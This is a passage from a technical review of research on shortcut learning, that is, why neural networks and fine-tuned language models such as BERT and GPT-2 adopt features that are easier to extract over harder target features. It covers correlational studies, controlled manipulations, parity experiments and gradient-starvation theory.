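| Agreement | the noun before the verb is singular | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
| Negative context | the sentence contains a negation | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
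| Filler-gap | the main verb is in the past tense | I knew what he recognized yesterday. | I knew what he recognized someone yesterday. |

Other competing features included sentence length and the presence of particular words. Some templates had simpler and harder versions, which brought the total to 20 datasets: seven for agreement, four for negative contexts and nine for filler-gap sentences. Lovering and colleagues treat each dataset as a data point with its own relative extractability.

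A target feature can be relatively easy or hard to learn depending on the feature it competes with. In the simpler agreement sentences, BERT needed 305 bits to learn whether the verb agreed with the nearest noun and 113 to learn whether it agreed with its subject, a ratio of 2.7. When the competing feature was whether the sentence began with one of a few set words, such as "often", BERT needed 12 bits to learn that feature and 150 to learn subject agreement, a ratio of 0.08. The hypothesis predicts that BERT will adopt subject agreement readily in the first case and only after many counterexamples in the second.

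Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned five models on each dataset, with three random seeds. Besides BERT and T5, they used RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but more thorough pre-training, and GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. The fifth model was an LSTM that started from GloVe word vectors, which don't change with context. When the target was easier to extract than the competing feature, the pre-trained models tended to follow the target even with fully ambiguous training data. When the target was much harder to extract, they needed a high evidence rate to do so.

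Lovering and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between relative extractability and the evidence threshold, and reported it for each model in an earlier version of their paper. A correlation of −1 would mean that datasets with more extractable targets always had lower thresholds. The final version of the paper excludes datasets on which a model could not learn each feature in isolation with at least 90% accuracy. The table gives both sets of results, along with the correlations for each feature's description length alone.

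| Model | Ratio, before filtering | Target alone | Competing alone | Ratio, after filtering | Target alone | Competing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.79 | 0.68 | −0.63 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.71 | 0.04 | −0.69 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.55 | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| GloVe LSTM | −0.58 | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.48 | 0.29 | −0.38 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.29 | −0.11 | −0.24 |

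The hypothesis predicts a positive correlation for the target alone, because a target that takes more bits should need more evidence. It predicts a negative correlation for the competing feature. Nearly all the correlations have the predicted sign, but after filtering, the ratio correlations for GPT-2 and the GloVe LSTM are not statistically significant.

Filtering removed only two of the 20 datasets for the four transformers, both with competing features that were very hard to learn. These were probably the filler-gap datasets whose competing feature was whether the nouns were singular. BERT needed over 3,000 bits for each of them and no more than 319 for any other competing feature. A model that can hardly detect the competing feature is bound to prefer the target, so these two datasets supported the hypothesis without testing it much. Removing them weakened GPT-2's correlation from −0.50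 to −0.29, which shows how much two easy cases can affect a correlation in a sample of 20.

### One feature at a time

Lovering and colleagues conclude that relative extractability usually predicts a model's behavior better than the absolute extractability of either feature. This is clearly true for BERT. For RoBERTa, the competing feature's extractability alone predicts behavior almost as well as the ratio. For T5, after filtering, the target feature's extractability alone predicts it considerably better than the ratio.

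RoBERTa's result may come from the choice of features. Its description lengths for the targets ranged only from 8 to 21 bits, while those for the competing features varied by a factor about twice as large, even without the two hardest. The ratio between them therefore mostly reflects the competing features. This doesn't explain T5's result, because its targets and the remaining competing features varied by about the same factor.

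The results also depend on the choice of measure. In the earlier version, Lovering and colleagues repeated the analysis with the area under the validation-loss curve, which is closely related to description length. T5's ratio correlation strengthened from −0.67 to −0.81, and BERT's weakened from −0.82 to −0.64. Because a similar measure reverses the order of the two models, these correlations are weak evidence of which model fits the hypothesis more closely.

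In the final version, Lovering and colleagues replace the threshold as the main outcome with the F-score averaged over all seven evidence rates, so high values now mean that the model adopts the target readily. The ratio correlates with this average at 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2, 0.57 for T5 and 0.14 for the GloVe LSTM. The target alone is still the best predictor for T5, at −0.91. GPT-2's correlation is much stronger than with the threshold, probably because the threshold marks only the point at which a model becomes nearly perfect, not how much it improved before that. The GloVe LSTM could learn only 11 of the 20 datasets, and needed 50% evidence for most of those, which left little variation to predict.

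The difference between the two description lengths often predicts the average F-score better than their ratio does. For BERT, the difference correlates with the F-score at 0.96 and the ratio at 0.79, and the difference also does better for T5 and GPT-2. This fits the formula that Marty and colleagues tested on handwritten digits, in which the switch to the harder feature depends on how many extra bits that feature requires, not on the ratio. The correlations use fewer than 20 datasets per model, so the evidence that the difference predicts better is only suggestive.

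### How far the correlations go

The evidence threshold can take only seven values, so a dataset that needs 6% evidence gets the same threshold as one that needs 10%. It is also strict, since a model that gets 97% of the competing-only examples right fails, just like one that gets none right. Nine of the 20 datasets are variations on one grammatical construction, so the datasets are not independent tests.

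Passing the threshold doesn't show that a model relies on the target alone. The English tests contain no target-only sentences because these are so difficult to write. For instance, a grammatical sentence with "ever" always contains some word that licenses it, and a model could learn the list of such words. Without target-only sentences, a model that answers 1 only when both features are present would get a perfect F-score. In English, the threshold therefore measures how much evidence it takes for a model to stop treating the competing feature as sufficient.

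Each dataset also contains just one target feature and one designated competitor, in sentences built from templates. Ordinary data contains more cues that a model could use instead of the target to handle counterexamples. In MNLI, for example, a negation cue could account for about half of the counterexamples to word overlap. An evidence rate calculated for one competing feature may therefore overstate how strongly the data pushes a model to adopt the target.

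Finally, these are correlations. The 20 datasets differ in grammar, sentence structure and vocabulary as well as in description length, and any of these could affect both how fast a model learns a feature and whether it uses it. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation. They propose changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning, for example by first training the model to parse sentences. Later experiments carried out this kind of intervention.

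### Fine-tuning with rewards

Lovering and colleagues gave their models the correct label for every example. Developers also fine-tune language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces text and receives a score, or reward, for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same relationship holds under reinforcement learning.

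In one set of experiments, GPT-2 continued the beginnings of film reviews and was rewarded for a positive tone if the target feature was present and a negative tone if it was absent. A separate model scored the tone. The features were short additions to the prompt. In one of the six tasks, the target was whether the prompt was labelled a "film" review or a "movie" review, and the competing feature was whether it started with "A". In the three tasks where the target was easier to extract than the competing feature, GPT-2 earned high rewards on prompts with only the competing feature, even without any contrary evidence. In the other three, it needed more contrary evidence the harder the target was to extract.

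| Target feature | Competing feature | Relative extractability | Evidence rate for high reward on competing-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| High rating out of ten | the word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces near the start | starts with a hyphen | 0.19 | 50% |

The order is as predicted, but the difference between 0.65 and 0.57 is within the variation Cruz and colleagues found when they repeated the measurements. The 50% figure is also doubtful, because GPT-2's reward on "both" prompts fell sharply at that evidence rate. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. At a 50% evidence rate, that policy is right for 75% of the training prompts, and it earns a high reward on competing-only prompts without using the target. Lovering and colleagues' threshold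 would have excluded this case, because it also counts errors on "both" examples.

Performance on target-only prompts improved with more evidence in the rating task, but not clearly in the other tasks. Cruz and colleagues also trained a small transformer from scratch on sequences of digits, with the same four targets the LSTM had learned, and it had similar trouble. It had to produce rising digits if the target was present and falling digits if it was absent. With "contains a 1", it earned over 90% of the maximum reward at an evidence rate of 10%. With "first digit equals last", it did not earn a high reward on competing-only or target-only prompts at that rate, and it needed far more evidence to behave almost optimally. Its reward on "both" prompts again fell sharply with hard targets and a lot of contrary evidence.

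These results suggest that models still prefer easier features when the training method changes, and that reinforcement learning makes it harder to move a model from the competing feature to the target. The results cover only successful runs, because Cruz and colleagues discarded those in which GPT-2 failed to earn a high reward on "neither" prompts, reasoning that developers would not use such a model. The tasks were also few, and in two of them the researchers deliberately made one of the features almost impossible to extract.

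### Predictions from a frozen model

All of these studies measured description length by training the model, or a classifier built on it, to detect each feature. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, instead took their measurements before fine-tuning the models. They tested eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, much more recent than BERT and GPT-2.

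The experiment used relations that the models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, but replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". A model was then fine-tuned on statements that connected some places with their new words, presented as facts about an invented novel, without mentioning continents. A model that has learned that Paris goes with "crab" can work out the word for Munich only if it uses what the two cities have in common.

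Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze trained a linear probe to read the original answer from the model's activations for each name. They first compressed the activations to 16 numbers, and they tested the probe only on names it had not seen. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy, measured relative to always guessing the most common answer, strongly predicted how well the fine-tuned model handled new names. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in all eleven models, and still between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for the number of answers, the number of training names, how often the names appear in a large text collection, and how accurately the model could state the original facts.

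The last of these controls concerns the difference between having information and having it in an easily extractable form. A model's ability to state the original facts correlated with its later performance at 0.63 to 0.74, but this fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 once Mehri and Schütze controlled for the probe's accuracy. The models' mistakes also tended to match the probe's. If a model gave Munich the word for Asia, Asia was often among the probe's highest-ranked answers for Munich. The wrong answer was among the probe's top three in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the names. It was among the original model's top three in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

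This answers part of the circularity objection, because the predictor comes from a frozen model and the outcome from a fine-tuned one. It also shows that accuracy can be a useful measure of extractability when the probe is weak enough for scores to vary. But Mehri and Schütze did not include a competing feature. Their models could instead memorise a word for every name, and all of them labelled their training names perfectly. Unlike memorisation, a competing feature gives an answer for every input, including new names. The experiment did not test how much contrary evidence a model would need to abandon such a feature.

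## What happens when a feature is made easier or harder to extract

Lovering and colleagues' correlations can't show that extractability causes a model's preference. A stronger test is to make one feature easier or harder to extract, keep everything else the same, and see whether networks rely on it more or less. Researchers have tried this with vectors, photographs, invented languages and strings of bits. Changing only extractability is hard because many ways of making a feature harder to extract also make it less informative.

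### An easy feature against a more reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly, and the networks favoured the feature that had been more decodable before training. The researchers generated 100 images for every combination of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, and drew training sets of 4,900 images in which, for example, every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange. When colour and shape were paired this way, a probe could decode colour from the trained network almost perfectly, but shape much less accurately. The less favoured feature was sometimes less decodable after training than before, even though it predicted every label.

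These image experiments measured which features the networks represented, not which ones they used. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output several features of their inputs. Even after the networks had learned all of the features, complexity and learning order affected how prominent each one was in the representations. A network that represents shape only weakly could therefore still use it to some extent.

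Hermann and Lampinen directly measured how much a network used each feature in a simpler experiment with 32-bit inputs. A single linear layer could read the easy feature from the first 16 bits. Extracting the hard feature from the other 16 required an exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did, from 50% to 100%. They trained a small fully connected network on 256 examples, then tested its use of each feature on data in which the other was uninformative.

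The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was close to useless, but it switched to the easy feature before the two were equally reliable. It already relied on the easy feature when that feature was right 80% of the time. The two features' errors were independent, so at that point they disagreed on 26% of examples. The hard feature was right in 69% of those disagreements, so the network would have been more accurate if it had followed the hard feature.

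Hermann and Lampinen also tracked training with the easy feature at 65%. Before training, a probe could decode the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the hard one only at chance. The network learned the easy feature first, then used it less as it learned the hard one, but never stopped using the easy feature completely.

This sequence suggests that the easy feature has an advantage because the network learns it first. *Representation biases* (2025) tested this by pre-training networks on the hard feature to reverse the order. This narrowed the gap between the two features in the representations, but learning order does not account for all of the gap.

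A network that learns an easier feature first can still learn the target feature later if it has enough data. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) gave a two-layer network an unlimited supply of new examples. The target feature always gave the correct label, and the competing feature agreed with it in a fixed share of examples. In one set of experiments both features were parities, so the researchers could set each one's difficulty by changing its number of bits. The network learned the target more slowly when the competing feature was simpler or agreed with the target more often. Even a competing feature almost as complex as the target slowed learning. But the network eventually learned the target perfectly even when the two features agreed in 99% of examples (an evidence rate of 1%).

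In this setting, an easy competing feature delays learning of the target feature but does not prevent it. The delay matters when data is limited. Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the target was associated with worse performance on datasets of fixed size. Hermann and Lampinen trained their network on only 256 examples, and the hard feature mispredicted the label in a tenth of them. Both facts made the network less likely to switch to the hard feature.

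### Changing a feature's scale

A linear feature and an exclusive-or are different functions, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when the same feature becomes easier. Hermann and colleagues designed their two-number datasets for that purpose. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. For each feature, a hidden number comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other. The sign of the number is the feature's guess at the class, and its predictivity is the probability that the guess is right:

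$$\rho = \Pr(y = \operatorname{sign}(z)) = \Phi(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $\mu$ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, which is where the researchers fixed the target. Amplification only rescales the feature afterwards. It can't change how often the sign matches the class, so it separates ease from predictivity more cleanly than most other manipulations.

Because both numbers carry information about the class, even an ideal classifier would use both to some degree. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure *shortcut bias*, a network's reliance on the competing feature beyond that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible error rate. They test the network on a 30-by-30 grid of values for the two numbers. An equivalent form of their measure is

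$$\text{reliance} = |2m_{\text{competing}} - 1| - |2m_{\text{target}} - 1|,$$

where each *m* is the share of grid points on which the network's answer matches the sign of that feature's number. The features disagree on half of the grid. If the network gives the agreed answer wherever they agree, reliance is the share of conflicting points on which it follows the competing feature minus the share on which it follows the target. A network that follows the competing feature on 80% of them has a reliance of 0.6. The bias is then

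$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

When both features have a predictivity of 90%, the optimal classifier weights them equally and its reliance is 0. When the competing feature's predictivity is 85%, the optimal classifier follows the target on about 84% of conflicting points, given the correlation of 0.6 between the two numbers within each class. Its reliance is about −0.67, so a network that followed each feature half the time would have a bias of 0.67. A positive bias doesn't always mean that the network follows the competing feature more often than the target.

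When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. If the competing feature was amplified enough, they could rely more on it even when it was less predictive than the target feature. These networks had eight layers of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

Hermann and colleagues then kept the data fixed and changed the network. Deeper networks had a larger bias when the competing feature was amplified 64 times relative to the target and predictivity was 85%. With both features at 90% predictivity and an amplification ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than an otherwise identical network with linear units. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, and they prove a corresponding result for a simplified ReLU network. Nesting, like amplification, also produced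 a bias. When both features had the same scale, networks relied more on the one that had passed through fewer random nonlinear layers.

This is good evidence that ease of extraction can cause a preference, because the information in the input stays the same while the preference changes. However, the networks in the vector experiments trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data). Given Qiu and colleagues' results, much longer training might have reduced the bias.

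### Object size and backgrounds

In an image version of the experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square at random positions. Separate hidden numbers set the colours of the two shapes, and the circle's colour was the competing feature. Hermann and colleagues enlarged the circle to as much as five times the square's area, which made its colour easier to find but no more informative. ResNet-18, a standard image network, was more biased towards the circle's colour when the circle was larger. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even if it was less predictive than the square's.

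A background usually covers much more of a photograph than the object does, so size could help explain why image classifiers often rely on backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of land birds and water birds onto land and water scenes. They trained a network to classify the bird, whose type matched the label in 99% of training images, and varied how often the background matched the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on test images in which bird and background disagreed. An optimal classifier would have been far less sensitive to the change, since the type of bird almost always predicted the label.

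Hermann and colleagues inferred from this, by elimination, that the background was more available than the bird. That inference derives availability from the behavior that availability is supposed to explain. Their next experiments avoided this problem by altering the images directly. They enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background, turned it gray, blurred it or added noise to it, with at least 500 training runs for each type of change. Each change made the networks rely more on the bird. The results were similar for a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with only its final layer trained on Waterbirds.

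Some of these changes also remove information. The most extreme condition removed all eight cells around the bird in a three-by-three grid, which left no background to classify. Heavy blurring or noise can make a forest hard for any observer to distinguish from a lake, so the background becomes less predictive in practice even though its nominal predictivity stays the same. Enlarging the bird makes it easier to see but also covers more of the background. The experiments with circles and squares are therefore better evidence about ease of extraction than the experiments with birds.

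*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how well a shortcut predicted the true label and found that the shortcut's measured availability rose with its predictivity. An experimenter can set availability and predictivity independently when generating data, but a measurement taken afterwards may reflect both.

Making the whole image harder to see doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to adopt the target cue. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a texture to small photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object. In another condition, the texture always matched, but they degraded the images. They trained simple classifiers on seven fixed representations, including the activations of several pre-trained networks, and tested the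 classifiers on images in which object and texture disagreed.

| Training data | Answers that match the object | Answers that match the texture |
|---|---|---|
| Texture matches in 10% of images (chance) | 57% | 5% |
| Texture matches in 75% | 45% | 29% |
| Texture always matches | 11% | 86% |
| Texture always matches, degraded images | 6% | 77% |

Degrading the images reduced accuracy on the object and left the texture dominant. Counterexamples in a quarter of the images had a much larger effect. This pattern held when Park and colleagues varied the strength of the texture from 0.15 to 0.50 on their scale. They conclude that degrading the input is no substitute for making the shortcut less reliable. Relative extractability would also predict that the texture stays dominant, if the degradation made objects harder to recognise along with textures.

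### Making a language harder to detect

A feature can affect what a network learns even when it is only a weak clue to the answer. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied why language models sometimes recall a fact in one language but not in another. They trained small transformers, most with about 2 million parameters, on facts such as the year and city of a person's birth. The facts were written in two invented languages, each a set of sentence templates made from random words. Names, cities and years were the same in both. Some facts appeared in both languages. The rest appeared in only one, and the models were tested on recalling them in the other.

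The models recalled more than 99% of facts when tested in the language they had learned them in. Accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Blum and colleagues suspected that the models with poor transfer had learned to identify the language early in training and then stored facts separately for each language. If people born in Bern happen to appear more often in one language than in the other, a model that doesn't know the facts yet can use the language to make a better guess about the city.

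Blum and colleagues varied how easily a model could detect the language by changing its *tokenizer*, which splits text into the units the model reads. In the original setup, every word was one unit and the two languages shared no template words, so a single template word was enough to identify the language. When each unit is a character, the model has to combine several to identify the language. But changing the tokenizer also changes the input length and vocabulary size, so they compared two character-based versions, one with both languages in lower case and another with one of the languages in upper case, so that almost any letter in a template indicated the language.

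Among models with the same share of facts in both languages, the all-lower-case ones had the highest cross-language accuracy. Blum and colleagues also compared internal activations just before the models answered. In models with poor transfer, activations for two sentences about the same city were more alike if the sentences were in the same language. This separation by language was stronger when letter case marked the language.

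The researchers measure the separation with a *unification score*. For each fact, it divides the average similarity of representations across languages by the average similarity within a language, so a score near 1 means that language makes little difference to the representations. Across training runs, the score correlated with cross-language accuracy at 0.97. The runs also differed in how many facts appeared in both languages, which had a strong effect of its own, so the correlation doesn't come from extractability alone.

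In a separate experiment, Blum and colleagues varied how useful the language clue was. They added the same number of new facts either to even out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages or to exaggerate the differences. Transfer was consistently worst when the differences were exaggerated. A clue did more harm when it was more informative and when it was easier to detect, as with predictivity and availability in images.

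When both languages are in lower case, they share their letters, so training on one language also adjusts the parts of the model that read the other. Putting one language in upper case removes most of this sharing, which could reduce transfer even if the model did not use the language as a clue. Another result supports the researchers' explanation. In experiments where no individual word revealed the language, adding more templates made it harder to work out which templates belonged together, and transfer improved substantially. Ten times as many facts, or ten times as much training, did not help. However, more templates also mean more varied wording for each fact, which might encourage general representations for other reasons.

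Some correlational evidence comes from ordinary language models. In four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, facts were more consistent between English and another language when the two languages shared more tokens, with an average correlation of 0.69. In a breakdown by source language, however, token overlap explained less than 1% of the variation for Japanese and Chinese.

### Noisy parities in Transformers and MLPs

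In the experiments with scale, backgrounds and letter case, the researchers had to argue that one feature was easier than another. Paren instead set the difficulty of each hidden parity through its length, and its predictivity by making the parity wrong in a fixed share of examples. The comparison was again between a transformer and a plain fully connected network, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

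When the data contained only one feature, the MLP did better than the transformer on long parities but worse on noisy ones, where it tended to memorise the errors. Both differences were greater with larger datasets.

In the next experiment, the data contained two features. One had 8 bits and a predictivity of 85%. The other had 6 to 12 bits and a predictivity of 50% to 100%. With 80,000 or more training examples, both networks learned to use the more predictive feature in every case, even when it was longer. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with 256 examples, by contrast, an easy feature overrode a more reliable one. When this experiment used fewer than 80,000 examples, the two networks differed slightly in the expected direction. The MLP was usually better at using a long, reliable feature, and the transformer was better at using the 8-bit feature when the other one was noisy. The transformer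 trained for more steps on larger datasets, while the MLP always trained for 10,000 steps.

The contrast was stronger when Paren combined five weak features with one strong one. Each weak feature was right 60% of the time, so a majority vote among them would be right 68% of the time. The strong feature was always right and had between 2 and 14 bits. Given 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they generally failed to use the strong feature once it had 10 or more bits.

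The exception is hard to explain by extractability alone. When the weak features had only 2 bits each, which made them as easy as possible to extract, both networks could use a strong feature of up to 12 bits. Easier weak features should have made the networks less likely to use the strong one. One possible reason is that longer weak features also gave the networks more material for memorisation. Five 6-bit features add 30 varying bits to the input and five 2-bit features add only 10, so changing the length changed more than how easy the features were to extract.

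Paren then generated new examples at every step so that the models could not memorise them. The MLP improved in all conditions. The transformer often got worse, and it failed to learn the strong feature at all when that feature was long.

The most demanding dataset contained five features in a strict order, in which harder features were also more reliable.

| Length of the feature | Predictivity |
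|---|---|
| 4 bits | 60% |
| 6 bits | 70% |
| 8 bits | 80% |
| 10 bits | 90% |
| 12 bits | 100% |

Whenever one feature was wrong, all the shorter ones were wrong too, so combining the easy features could not make up for missing a hard one. Trained on 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached almost 78% accuracy on new data, which is far above the best MLP and close to what a network would score by following the 8-bit feature alone. With larger datasets, the MLP did much better than the transformer, which never fully fitted its training data. Neither network came close to 100% on new data.

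The transformer and the MLP differed in more than architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters. It also trained with weight decay and dropout, which discourage memorisation and could account for some of its resistance to noise. The MLP trained with neither. Paren acknowledges that the results reflect these choices as well as the architectures.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, found a similar pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks in several of the earlier experiments. They computed each label from a clean string of bits, then randomly flipped some of the bits before giving the string to the network, and trained each architecture 300 times with varied settings. When the rule was a majority vote among an odd number of hidden bits, the median transformer did better on noisy data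 than the best LSTM. Transformers also learned a 4-bit parity hidden in 20 bits more often than LSTMs.

Transformers usually failed, however, when the rule was a random function of five to eight bits. This failure alone doesn't prove a preference for simple rules, because the noise changes which rule is best. If a single flipped bit often changes the correct answer, the most accurate guess from a noisy string may come from a simpler rule than the original. The transformers' accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible.

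Peters and colleagues therefore chose a complex rule and a much simpler alternative that had almost no advantage in accuracy on noisy strings. They measured a rule's complexity by its *sensitivity*, the average number of single-bit changes that would alter its answer. A parity of five bits has a sensitivity of 5, and a majority vote among five bits about 1.9. The transformers converged on the simpler rule, while the LSTMs memorised their training data and learned neither. When the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the complex rule, but only if the strength of the reward was within a narrow range.

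### Is extractability a property of the feature?

Some rankings are the same across architectures. Hermann and Lampinen found the same order of colour, shape and texture in both of their image networks, and longer parities are generally harder for both of Paren's networks.

How much harder one feature is to extract than another depends heavily on the learner. Amplifying a feature makes a nonlinear network rely on it more but has little effect on a linear one. Blum and colleagues' invented languages are trivial to tell apart for a model that reads whole words but much harder for one that reads the same text character by character. When Paren trained very small networks on a constant supply of new examples, an MLP with 2,000 parameters reliably learned parities of up to 18 bits, while a transformer with about 40,000 struggled with 8. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, on textured images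 of handwritten digits, the texture always matched the digit in the first phase of training. After a short second phase, a small convolutional network followed the texture on 90% of images where the texture and digit conflicted, and a small attention-based network did so on 40%.

Extractability is therefore best treated as a property of both the feature and the learner, including the learner's input format, starting weights and training budget. Lovering and colleagues' method allows for this by measuring description length separately for each model. Even so, models with equal description-length ratios may adopt different features. Paren's results suggest that architectures differ in how they trade ease against reliability, so two models could need different amounts of contrary evidence to adopt a target feature even if it is equally hard for both to learn on its own.

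## Why the easier feature tends to win

Networks often adopt the feature that is easier to extract, even when a harder one predicts the labels better. Researchers have attributed this to how gradient descent distributes the error signal, how very wide networks measure similarity between inputs, and how many bits it takes to learn a feature. These explanations rest on different assumptions and lead to different predictions about whether more data should change which feature the network adopts.

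### How strong the preference can be

Shah and colleagues trained networks on a dataset in which each input had 50 coordinates, and every coordinate predicted the label perfectly. One coordinate was simple, needing a single cut to separate the classes, while each of the other 49 needed four. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the simple coordinate alone. Shuffling the other 49 changed neither the networks' predictions nor their confidence. When the researchers removed the simple coordinate, networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and predicted every label correctly.

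The preference persisted when the simple coordinate was less reliable. In another dataset, that coordinate carried no information in 10% of examples, so a network using it alone could get at most 95% right. The complex coordinates, now with seven bands each, still predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks did not use them and scored 94% to 95% on new data. They scored at least 98% on their training data, so they must have memorised many of the examples that could not be classified from the simple coordinate. Shah and colleagues searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and the best settings they found did not change this.

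They also proved a version of the result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Its inputs have one simple coordinate, one coordinate with three bands, and many coordinates of pure noise. After a small, fixed number of training steps, the weights on the simple coordinate are larger than those on the banded one by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of coordinates. This gap arises in the first steps because gradient descent gets almost no initial signal from the banded coordinate. One class sits at 0 and the other is split between −1 and 1, so both have the same average. The proof assumes small random starting weights, large steps, a fixed output layer, and a loss that stops producing any gradient once the network classifies an example with enough margin. By the time the simple coordinate fits the data, little gradient remains for learning the banded one.

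These results depend on artificial data in which the features are known in advance. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and formalises simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. The theories below each define a feature differently, so they are hard to compare directly.

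### How an easy feature uses up the gradient

Gradient descent changes a network's weights in response to its remaining error. With two classes and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the strength of the push from one example is

$$g(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}},$$

where *m* is the log-odds that the network gives to the correct label. An undecided network has *m* = 0 and gets a push of 0.5. A network that is 99.3% confident in the correct label has *m* = 5 and gets a push of 0.007, about 75 times weaker. If an easy feature produced that confidence, the harder feature has to develop on what little gradient remains.

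In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect *gradient starvation*. They analysed a network whose inputs always contain one feature and only sometimes contain another, and showed that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one.

The formula may also explain why a few counterexamples can matter so much. If a network follows the competing feature with log-odds of 5, it assigns log-odds of −5 to the correct label of a counterexample. The counterexample's push is then 0.993, as strong as that of about 150 ambiguous examples combined. But the formula does not predict what the network will learn in response. It might learn the target feature, or it might memorise the counterexample, as Shah and colleagues' networks seem to have done.

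Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated the effect with two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

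Their theory treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights. This is accurate for extremely wide networks, because training hardly changes the features that such networks compute. Each feature is a direction in which the output can move, with a strength *s*, and the trained network has a response *z* to it. For two features that partly share their examples, with feature 1 the stronger, Pezeshki and colleagues prove that

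$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d (s_1^2)} < 0,$$

where the asterisk marks the end of training. Making the strong feature stronger therefore reduces the network's final response to the weak one, rather than just delaying it. If each feature has examples of its own, the effect disappears. The proof covers only two classes and two weakly coupled features. Hermann and colleagues also object that "strength" here combines how well a feature predicts the label with how easy it is to extract, so the theorem cannot separate the two.

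The theory suggests a remedy, which Pezeshki and colleagues call *spectral decoupling*. It penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This stops the network from becoming extremely confident from the easy feature, so some error signal remains for the others. They tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A standard network got 23.7% of the test images right, and a network with the penalty got 68.4%. On blank images that had only the misleading colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so the penalised network had learned the colour cue too. It was less confident in that cue, and the digit's shape could override it.

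This is weaker evidence for starvation than it appears. Because of label noise, shape could predict only 75% of the labels, while colour predicted about 85% across the two sets of training images. The standard network was following the more reliable cue, as would any learner that minimises training error. The researchers also tuned the penalty on the test images. The experiment shows that the penalty can change how a network balances two features, but not that starvation caused the original imbalance.

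### An advantage without competition

Gradient starvation requires the two features to compete to reduce the same loss. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann removed that competition by giving each feature its own output, so learning the easy feature did not reduce the error on the hard one. In their simplest experiment, the networks perfectly learned both the easy feature, which was the value of one input bit, and the hard one, which was the parity of four others.

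Even so, the easy feature explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature. Besides learning order, part of this gap may arise because a network can compute a parity through many different intermediate steps, so activity related to the hard feature need not correlate with the feature's final value. The gap disappeared when the researchers counted all activity related to the four bits and also trained the network on the hard feature first.

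The imbalance affected new classifiers that Lampinen and colleagues trained on the networks' representations. These classifiers were trained to predict a label that the two features matched equally often. They used both features about equally when both were unreliable, but increasingly favoured the easy one as both became more reliable. A pre-trained model could similarly pass on a preference for the easier feature even if it had learned the harder one.

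There were exceptions. Image networks with residual connections, which carry activations past some layers, represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. Fully connected networks slightly favoured the hard feature when the researchers trained them to convergence with moderate dropout and the Adam optimiser.

### What wide networks treat as similar

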